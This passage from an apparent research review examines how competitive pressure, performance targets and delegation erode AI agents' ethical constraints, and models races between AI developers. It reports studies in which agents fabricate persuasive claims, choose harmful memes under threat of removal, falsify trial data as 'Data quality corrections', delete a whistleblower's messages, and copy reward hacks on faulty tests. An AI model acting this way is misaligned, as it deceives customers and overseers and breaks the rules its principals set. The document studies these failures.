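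| Misconduct | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
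| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The most striking figure is Qwen's 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell, and after text feedback the two models had similar rates. "Disinformation" means any number that the source does not contain. One flagged post said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78.

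The paper's abstract also makes the link between winning and misconduct look stronger than it is. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama after text feedback and the second from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers. El and Zou compared each trained model only with its untrained original, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the selection of winners.

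El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to real people. They showed pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. This confirms that the training made the text more persuasive. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't punish a seller for a false description the way real customers might.

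When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of with short biographies, populism and sales misrepresentation rose again. On average, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

More intensive training had a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using only the evidence supplied. The reward depended almost entirely on how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction. When the juror started out 10 percent convinced, the models invented about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 training steps.

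Some of these inventions were mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, so the models did not have to invent evidence to win, but the reward was the same either way. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by telling the models which tactics were acceptable, showing them some honest examples and penalising misconduct during training. A lender could do the same, but it would have to pay for a way to detect misleading pitches.

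Agents can also adapt without retraining. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that before such adaptation, permission to deceive makes bidding agents lie more often but not win more often.

### Targets and the threat of removal

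Pressure can also come from what an agent reads while it works. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an agent reads about a news event, chooses an internet meme to post and earns points according to the meme's popularity. The prompt warns that the platform may remove unethical or harmful memes. In the high-pressure version, the agent must also reach 50,000 points or drop out of the game.

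Across ten models, agents chose harmful memes 43 percent of the time on average without this pressure and 58 percent with it, a rise of 14.83 percentage points. The rate rose for every model. It went from 39 to 61 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 31 to 38 percent for Mistral Small. Agents chose harmful memes from the start, before they had time to fall behind.

To find the cause, Sakib and colleagues varied each part of the pressure separately for three of the models. The rule that agents must hit the target or leave the game raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent even when worded calmly, though the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. Telling agents to maximise their points aggressively, using threatening language and setting a higher target did not increase harmful choices. If this holds for sales, a lender would do more damage by telling its agent that it will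 be replaced for missing a quota than by telling it to sell as much as possible.

After allowing for removals, the best harmful meme was worth about half as much as the best harmless one, and it was worth less in every event. Agents did not know the exact payoffs and seem to have assumed that offensive content was worth more. Pressure can therefore weaken an ethical constraint even when following it would not lower the agent's payoff, as long as the agent expects that it would. Harmful choices did not fall when the researchers raised the chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent and told the agents.

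Pressure also made misconduct harder to spot in the agents' reasoning. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them on their own, but when agents chose among the same memes under pressure, they mentioned harm or risk in their reasoning for only 49. A manager who relied on an agent's explanations would miss many of the bad choices.

When the researchers sorted 380 of the choices counted as harmful by hand, they judged 228 to be merely edgy. The agents received only a warning about removal, which is weaker than an instruction to act ethically.

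*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios. Each gives the agent a job, a set of files, explicit rules and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who meet the medical criteria. It needs 50 patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 and recorded the changes as "Data quality corrections".

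In the benchmark's current version, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranges from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. It is 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 43.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nine of the twelve models are at 25 percent or more.

Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that only makes clear how much depends on it. The wording made little difference. Across all the models, agents broke the rules in about 34 percent of runs with an order and 29 percent without one. The setting could matter far more. Agents manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when preparing a very similar grant application.

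The agents mostly seem to have understood the rules. When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own violations, the models called 247 of the 298 unethical. That question draws attention to ethics in a way the original task did not, so a reminder at the right moment might prevent some violations.

Li, Fung and colleagues compared newer models from nine product families with their predecessors and found that the rate of violations had risen in four families and fallen in five. OpenAI's rose from 6.3 percent with GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent with GPT-5.5. A lender that upgrades its agent to keep up with rivals could therefore end up with a less honest agent, even if its instructions stay the same. However, every scenario in the benchmark includes a target, so the results can't show how many violations the targets caused.

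Models differ just as widely when nobody tells them to behave ethically. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional firm, with orders to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The executive injured a whistleblower and told the agent to delete the victim's messages. Agents deleted them in 105 of 160 runs, but four models never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. A principal's choice of model may therefore matter more than the wording of its instructions.

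### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent may also start breaking a rule because it sees other agents do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

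Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Approval had some effect even without an example to copy. When agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted, but 82 percent copied one that the record showed as accepted.

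Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the agents in these networks cheated.

In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting agents regularly might reduce cheating. Using a different model might also help, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

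Vaid's agents were teammates with no rivals, so competition did not cause their cheating. But if pressure leads one agent to cheat, the habit could spread to agents under no pressure. If a lender's shared records mark every completed sale as a success, a misleading pitch that works once could soon be repeated in hundreds of conversations.

### Whether simulations exaggerate the effect

*DecepEval* (2026) points out that tests of deception often use heavily simplified settings, such as card games. The experiments on targets and cheating are more realistic, but their designers built a conflict into every task. Li, Fung and colleagues warn against treating their results as estimates of how often deployed agents misbehave. Suppose one loan application in a hundred tempts an agent to break a rule, and the agent breaks it in 30 percent of those cases. The agent would then mislead 0.3 percent of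 applicants, or 300 out of 100,000.

Tests can also count errors as lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore checks that an agent knows the truth (for example, that a customer is owed a refund) before counting a false statement as deception.

Rivasseau notes that agents may also realise they are being tested, as Claude Fable 5 did in its vending machine test, and could then behave better or worse than they would in real work.

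Some results may understate the problem. El and Zou trained small models only briefly, and the longer training by Wei and colleagues led to far more fabrication. A company that keeps training its agent on sales data could cause even more. El and Zou add that simulated customers will become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them.

The evidence that pressure can weaken an ethical instruction is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how often it does. Some Claude Opus models never broke the rules when given a target or after seeing a cheat, which suggests that developers can prevent much of this weakening, at least in these tests.

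### Letting agents report one another

A platform where agents compete could also punish misconduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated three such settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents were well behaved. The researchers had made the rest behave worse, with aggressive prompts or by training them on unrelated bad examples, such as harmful advice and insecure code. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules.

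When the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, the badly behaved ones filed false reports against honest competitors. Those trained on unrelated bad examples did this without being told to abuse the system. In the marketing and chatbot settings, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, the badly behaved agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

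Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small AI model check reports and by tracking how reliable each reporter had been. If v of an agent's reports turned out to be valid and f turned out to be false, its reputation is:

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of two-thirds, just enough for one report to trigger a check. An agent with a worse record needs others to support its accusation. But with this formula, an agent can offset false reports with true ones. The most robust version therefore counts each false report more heavily than the last, replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). An agent with three valid and three false reports has a reputation of 0.56 under the simple formula and 0.21 under the stricter one with k = 3.

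The stricter version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Its scores ranged from 1.77 to 4.47, where 1 is the score for removing agents at random. Removing anyone who filed a false report sometimes worked better, but in one case it did worse than random removal because honest agents also make mistakes.

A loan comparison site could use a similar system to expel agents that hide interest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also proposes reputation penalties that a marketplace operator can impose. Removing dishonest rivals would help honest lenders even if the threat of removal changed nobody's conduct. Ye and Steinhardt measured only which agents the platform removed, and the meme game gives some reason to doubt that penalties deter agents.

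The system also depends on honest agents to report the others. Honest agents made up half of every simulated population. If competition had already driven most of them out of a market, the platform would receive fewer true reports and more false ones.

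## Handing sensitive work to less constrained AI

Even if the lender's agent keeps following its instruction to sell honestly when under pressure, the lender can still get a misleading sales pitch. It could pay an outside marketing firm whose AI has no such instruction, or have a less constrained model write the pitch. It could also give its own agent a goal, such as moving more applicants to the six-year loan, and never ask how the agent does it. The instruction would stay in place, and an agent that follows it would still do nearly all of the lender's work.

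### Hiring someone to be selfish

People handed off unpleasant decisions long before AI agents existed. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that principals feel less responsible, while agents feel they are only carrying out orders.

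Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) tested whether delegation also protects the principal from other people's anger. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each, or let the second player decide. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

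First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating also earned first players the most, 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

When somebody could punish them, 56 percent of first players delegated, compared with 17 percent when nobody could. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second, and the punishers never learned to blame delegators more.

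Delegation mostly changed who made the unfair choice. When first players faced punishment and had to decide for themselves, 38 percent chose the unfair split. When they could delegate, only 17 percent chose it themselves, but second players chose it in another 22 percent of groups, so the total was about the same. These percentages come from only 32 groups without delegation and 36 with it.

In another version, the first player could delegate to a die with a known 40 percent chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as when a person made that choice. If people see an AI as more like a die than a person, a lender might deflect less blame by using another model than by hiring a marketing firm.

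Using an intermediary can also increase the punishment a decision maker receives. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott, reported in *Shifting blame?*, a decision maker chose how to divide money, and sometimes a spokesperson announced the result. When the spokesperson announced an unfair division and there was room to shift blame, recipients punished the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. The spokesperson only delivered the decision, unlike the second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, who made it. A lender that writes a misleading pitch and pays a broker to read it out may therefore get less protection from blame than one that leaves the pitch to the broker.

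### Vague goals and obedient machines

A principal who uses AI can avoid responsibility without involving another person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls, with a payment of one cent for each point they reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

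| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar when participants could choose whether to delegate. Participants who set the dial never had to tell the program to lie.

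The 15 percent figure partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues classified participants. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

A vague instruction doesn't always excuse the principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that principals often can't state their preferences fully, and that language models are useful partly because they can fill in the gaps. An intent-aligned agent given a vague sales target has to guess whether the lender would accept a misleading pitch. If it guesses correctly that the lender would, it can mislead applicants and still be intent-aligned.

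Köbis and colleagues also compared AI agents with human ones by asking 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions requested some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they requested more of it from AI agents. Across this experiment and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while AI agents carried out about 60 to 95 percent.

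At those rates, a lender that made 1,000 such requests would get 250 to 400 of them done if it used human staff, and 600 to 950 if it used AI. It might also make more requests, because AI makes delegation cheaper. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will grow because developers currently design AI to please its users.

The AI agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old. Some newer models refuse far more often, as the tests with performance targets showed, but others do not. A principal who can choose between models can pick one that rarely refuses. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose agents after seeing the agents' past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than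 a fully dishonest person.

The wording of a constraint mattered too. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour in the die-roll task, but the other three models still mostly cheated on request. The most effective message was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's request. An instruction to "act ethically" may therefore do little when someone inside the firm asks for something specific and dishonest.

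### Individuals who compete with one another

An individual can switch to a less constrained AI more easily than a firm can, because they have no colleagues to persuade or contracts to change. The tax experiment shows how this might affect tax returns. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent report their income, on which they owed a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and AI agents 82.9 percent. The gap is small, but AI agents were much more likely than human agents to obey a request to declare nothing.

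Tax evasion can also give people an advantage over honest competitors. Suppose two self-employed decorators each earn $50,000 and owe 35 percent of it in tax. One has an AI prepare a return that leaves out $10,000 of income, which saves her $3,500. She could then cut her prices by 7 percent and still take home more than her honest rival. If his AI refuses to leave out any income, he can either keep losing customers to her or try another AI.

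Job applicants face similar pressure. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays significantly raised hiring rates, and report that many firms now receive several times as many applications as in previous years. An applicant whose AI won't exaggerate therefore competes with more people, some of whom may have used an AI that will. If everyone exaggerates, employers stop believing the applications and nobody gains, but an applicant who is the only one to stop exaggerating still looks worse than the others.

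In bargaining, an individual might use a less constrained AI to invent a competing offer or to hide their identity, which Shahidi and colleagues list among the ordinary reasons for using an intermediary. But a less constrained model may be a worse negotiator. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites experiments in which consumers who delegated transactions to weaker models were at a systematic financial disadvantage. Someone who switches to a weaker model because it will lie could lose more through poor bargaining than they gain from the lies.

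### How much refused work reappears

How much a constraint achieves depends on what happens to the work it stops. The leakage rate measures this:

leakage rate = unethical work that reappears elsewhere ÷ unethical work the constraint stopped here

Suppose the lender's agent refuses 100 requests for misleading pitches in a year. A sales manager sends all 100 to a less constrained model, which fulfills 60 and refuses the rest, so the leakage rate is 60 percent and the constraint has prevented 40 pitches. If the manager had given up on half the requests because redirecting them was too much trouble, the other model would have fulfilled 30, for a leakage rate of 30 percent.

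The 60 percent in this example matches the low end of what Köbis and colleagues found for AI agents. If human contractors complied as often as the human agents in that study, the rate would fall to between 25 and 40 percent. But a manager who can try several models will soon learn which one writes the most pitches, so the rate depends more on the most compliant model available than on the average one.

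Overall figures can hide leakage. If the lender's agents handle 2,000 tasks a year, the 60 pitches written elsewhere are only 3 percent of them. The lender could accurately report that a constrained agent does 97 percent of its AI work, even though most of the misconduct the lender meant to prevent still happens.

The rate can also exceed 100 percent. If a marketing firm writes the 60 pitches and then sells each to another lender that would otherwise have sold honestly, the refusals have led to 120 misleading pitches. The calculation should leave out pitches that would have existed anyway. If the marketing firm had already written 20 of the 60 for other clients, only 40 count towards the rate.

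Customers can also cause leakage. In the earlier example of the replacement argument, 30 of 100 applicants went to a dishonest rival, a leakage rate of 30 percent.

Economists have estimated similar rates for pollution, because a country that restricts carbon emissions may drive some of them abroad. Branger and Quirion's *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014) combined 25 studies based on economic models rather than measured emissions. The estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. In scenarios where imports were also charged for their carbon, the average fell to 6 percent.

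Leakage rates for AI could be much higher, since a factory takes years to move but a manager can send a task to another model in minutes. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment suggests what might happen when moving the work is free. The option to delegate reduced first players' own unfair choices by about 21 percentage points, but second players' unfair choices offset the whole reduction, a leakage rate of about 100 percent. Labour abuse by subcontractors may be the closest comparison because the buyer can avoid knowing about it, which also makes its leakage rate harder to measure.

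### A delegate that nobody uses

A less constrained AI could change outcomes even if nobody gives it any work. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose an AI model to bargain, negotiate or persuade for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as what information the parties share and how many rounds they have, to make the outcome as fair or efficient as possible.

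In one of their examples, Alice and Bob can choose between four models, and the regulator wants a fair outcome. Under the best available rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can use too. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which fairness is 0.990 and neither party wants the new model. Releasing the model thus raises Alice's earnings to 0.52 and lowers Bob's to 0.46, even though neither of them uses it.

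Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. To measure how often it occurs, they used records of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models and calculated what would happen as each model became available. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, a release often helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither party used the new model.

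Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the effect went from 25.0 to 40.6 percent of the cases in which one party gained and the other lost. The regulator might respond to a release by banning a different model and changing the rules, which gave a release more ways to shift the outcome. The effect eventually became less common as the regulator could ban more models.

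The models in these games differed in how they bargained, and the study did not sort them by ethical constraints. But the availability of an unconstrained delegate could have a similar effect, even if nobody uses it. Suppose a regulator wants lenders' own agents to disclose total interest, but expects lenders to respond by moving sales to outside brokers that disclose even less. The regulator settles for a weaker rule, and no lender hires a broker. The leakage rate is zero, yet borrowers learn less than they would have without the brokers.

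Shapira and colleagues present their results as controlled evidence, not as a measurement of real markets. The regulator in their study knows how every model would perform under every set of rules and recalculates the best choice after each release. A real regulator knows much less and changes rules slowly, so it might not respond to an unused model at all.

### When leakage fails

Handing work to a less constrained AI pays only if the gain exceeds the intermediary's fee plus the expected cost of discovery. Suppose a misleading pitch is worth $60 per loan to a lender, and a broker charges $25 to deliver it. If one such loan in 200 leads to a complaint that costs the lender $8,000, the expected cost of discovery is $40 per loan, and the lender loses $5 each time it uses the broker. If only one in 400 does, the lender gains $15 per loan. The lender's share of that $8,000 depends on how far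 a court would hold it liable for the broker's conduct.

Using AI may make misconduct easier to discover because, as Köbis and colleagues note, delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A manager can hint to a broker over lunch, but has to give a model its task in writing. A vague sales target leaves less evidence, although an investigator could still compare what the model told applicants with the terms of their loans.

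Leakage also fails when the sensitive task is hard to separate from the rest of the work. An outside firm can write a misleading advertisement, but if the lender's own agent handles the application, the agent will mention the extra interest before the borrower signs. To benefit from the advertisement, the lender would have to outsource the whole sale and share its customer data and part of its profit with the outside firm. A constrained agent could also refuse to commission work that it is not allowed to do itself. A manager could still hire the marketing firm directly, but leakage would be harder in firms where agents choose the contractors.

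Customers and business partners can make leakage unprofitable if they can detect it. In Ao and Wu's model, an agent that can only cooperate is useful because other people see the constraint and cooperate in response. In one extension, the constraint occasionally fails and leaves the choice to the user. As long as this is rare, conditional cooperators still respond to the constraint, so the user keeps most of their trust and can sometimes defect. A slightly leaky constraint can therefore be more attractive than a perfect one, and people keep using it even when conditional cooperators are rarer. Selfish players then exploit its users for longer, which further reduces the share of conditional cooperators.

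The benefit disappears if the constraint fails so often that no one is persuaded to cooperate by seeing it. A lender that sends 3 percent of its work to a broker might keep its reputation for honesty, while one that sends 40 percent probably would not. But customers can respond to this difference only if they know which loans the broker sold.

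## How AI developers set limits when rivals offer fewer

When a lender rents an AI agent, the agent comes with limits set by its developer. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests by default, and some add filters that block particular answers. They also publish usage policies that forbid certain uses. The lender can add instructions, but it can't remove the developer's limits on its own.

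A customer can sometimes get an exemption from a developer's limits. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), trusted users can obtain exemptions from classifiers, the filters that guard against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes plans to judge such customers by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is.

A developer's limits apply to all its customers, including those who would never have chosen them. But customers who dislike the limits can switch to another developer, so the developer is in much the same position as the honest lender. If its model refuses to write misleading sales pitches and a rival's model writes them, the developer may lose business. Economists have mostly studied a different contest, a race to build powerful AI first, in which developers give up safety for speed.

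### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

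Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

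se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', each chooses a safety level s of µ/(ne), or complete safety if this is more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in determining who wins, and e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. With µ at 1.5 and e at 1, the chance of disaster, 1 − s, is 25 percent with two teams, 50 percent with three and 70 percent with five. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster its own unsafe AI could cause. Halving e eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 40 percent with five.

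Information makes the race more dangerous, as the model's formulas show for the same µ and e:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

When all capabilities are public, the strongest team's lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of at most 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

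### The same resources divided among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school where two of the three economists work.

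A simplified example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows how this can happen. The firms in an industry share $100 billion equally. Each firm's chance of being first is its share of what the industry spends on speed, and the chance of disaster is the fraction of the $100 billion that goes to speed. The first firm earns $100 billion if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm $100 billion. If one firm spends x on speed and the whole industry spends X, both in units of $100 billion, the firm's expected payoff is:

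(x/X)(1 − X) − X

When each of n firms chooses its best x given what the others do, X comes to (n − 1)/(2n).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | +$12.5 billion |
| 3 | 33% | −$11.1 billion |
| 5 | 40% | −$28 billion |

With three or more firms, each firm expects to lose from the race but would not gain by leaving it. If one of the five firms spent its whole $20 billion on safety, the other four would each raise their spending on speed from $8 billion to about $9.4 billion. The chance of disaster would fall only to 37.5 percent, and the firm that stopped racing would expect to lose $37.5 billion instead of $28 billion.

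Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety.

They are more hopeful about what one firm can do than this example suggests. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and sometimes every firm ends up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. In his model, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power that each lab spends on capability research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe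 from 75 to about 4 percent. When only one lab observes the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between the common limit and the single-lab limit is more informative than either figure.

### When rivalry makes developers more careful

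*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which developers are most reckless when there are two of them and become less reckless as competitors are added. Each developer chooses how much its AI may do independently, and the least restricted AI determines the risk for everyone. All developers end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends only on the developer most eager to win.

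For a developer at that common level, the benefit of loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which gives 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's lack of caution does harm only if that team wins, so the harm matters less to it when more teams compete. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens beyond the others endangers itself whether or not it wins.

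Developers may also restrain one another if they can respond to each other's moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A firm that gets ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium but racing is not, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Holding back becomes harder when firms can hide their progress, because one can build up a lead before the other reacts. Secrecy is safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and cannot respond to each other.

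*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also delay the release of AI, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experience.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had just done so. Being ahead tended to make them choose it less often.

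Race models fit some of a developer's limits better than others. In these models, developers have a selfish reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt them too. Developers lack that reason for many ordinary ethical limits. A misleading loan pitch, for example, hurts the borrower, and the developer may never hear about it. But selling AI to lenders is also less winner-take-all than the race to AGI, so a developer that loses a few customers over honesty keeps its other customers.

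### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy had always stated, however, that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

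On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment. The new policy separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

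Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. One example is security against the most capable state hackers, which is not currently possible, according to a report by the research organisation RAND. Without rivals, however, a developer could wait until it could provide such safeguards.

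The policy now includes three commitments that depend on competitors. They concern models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
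- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

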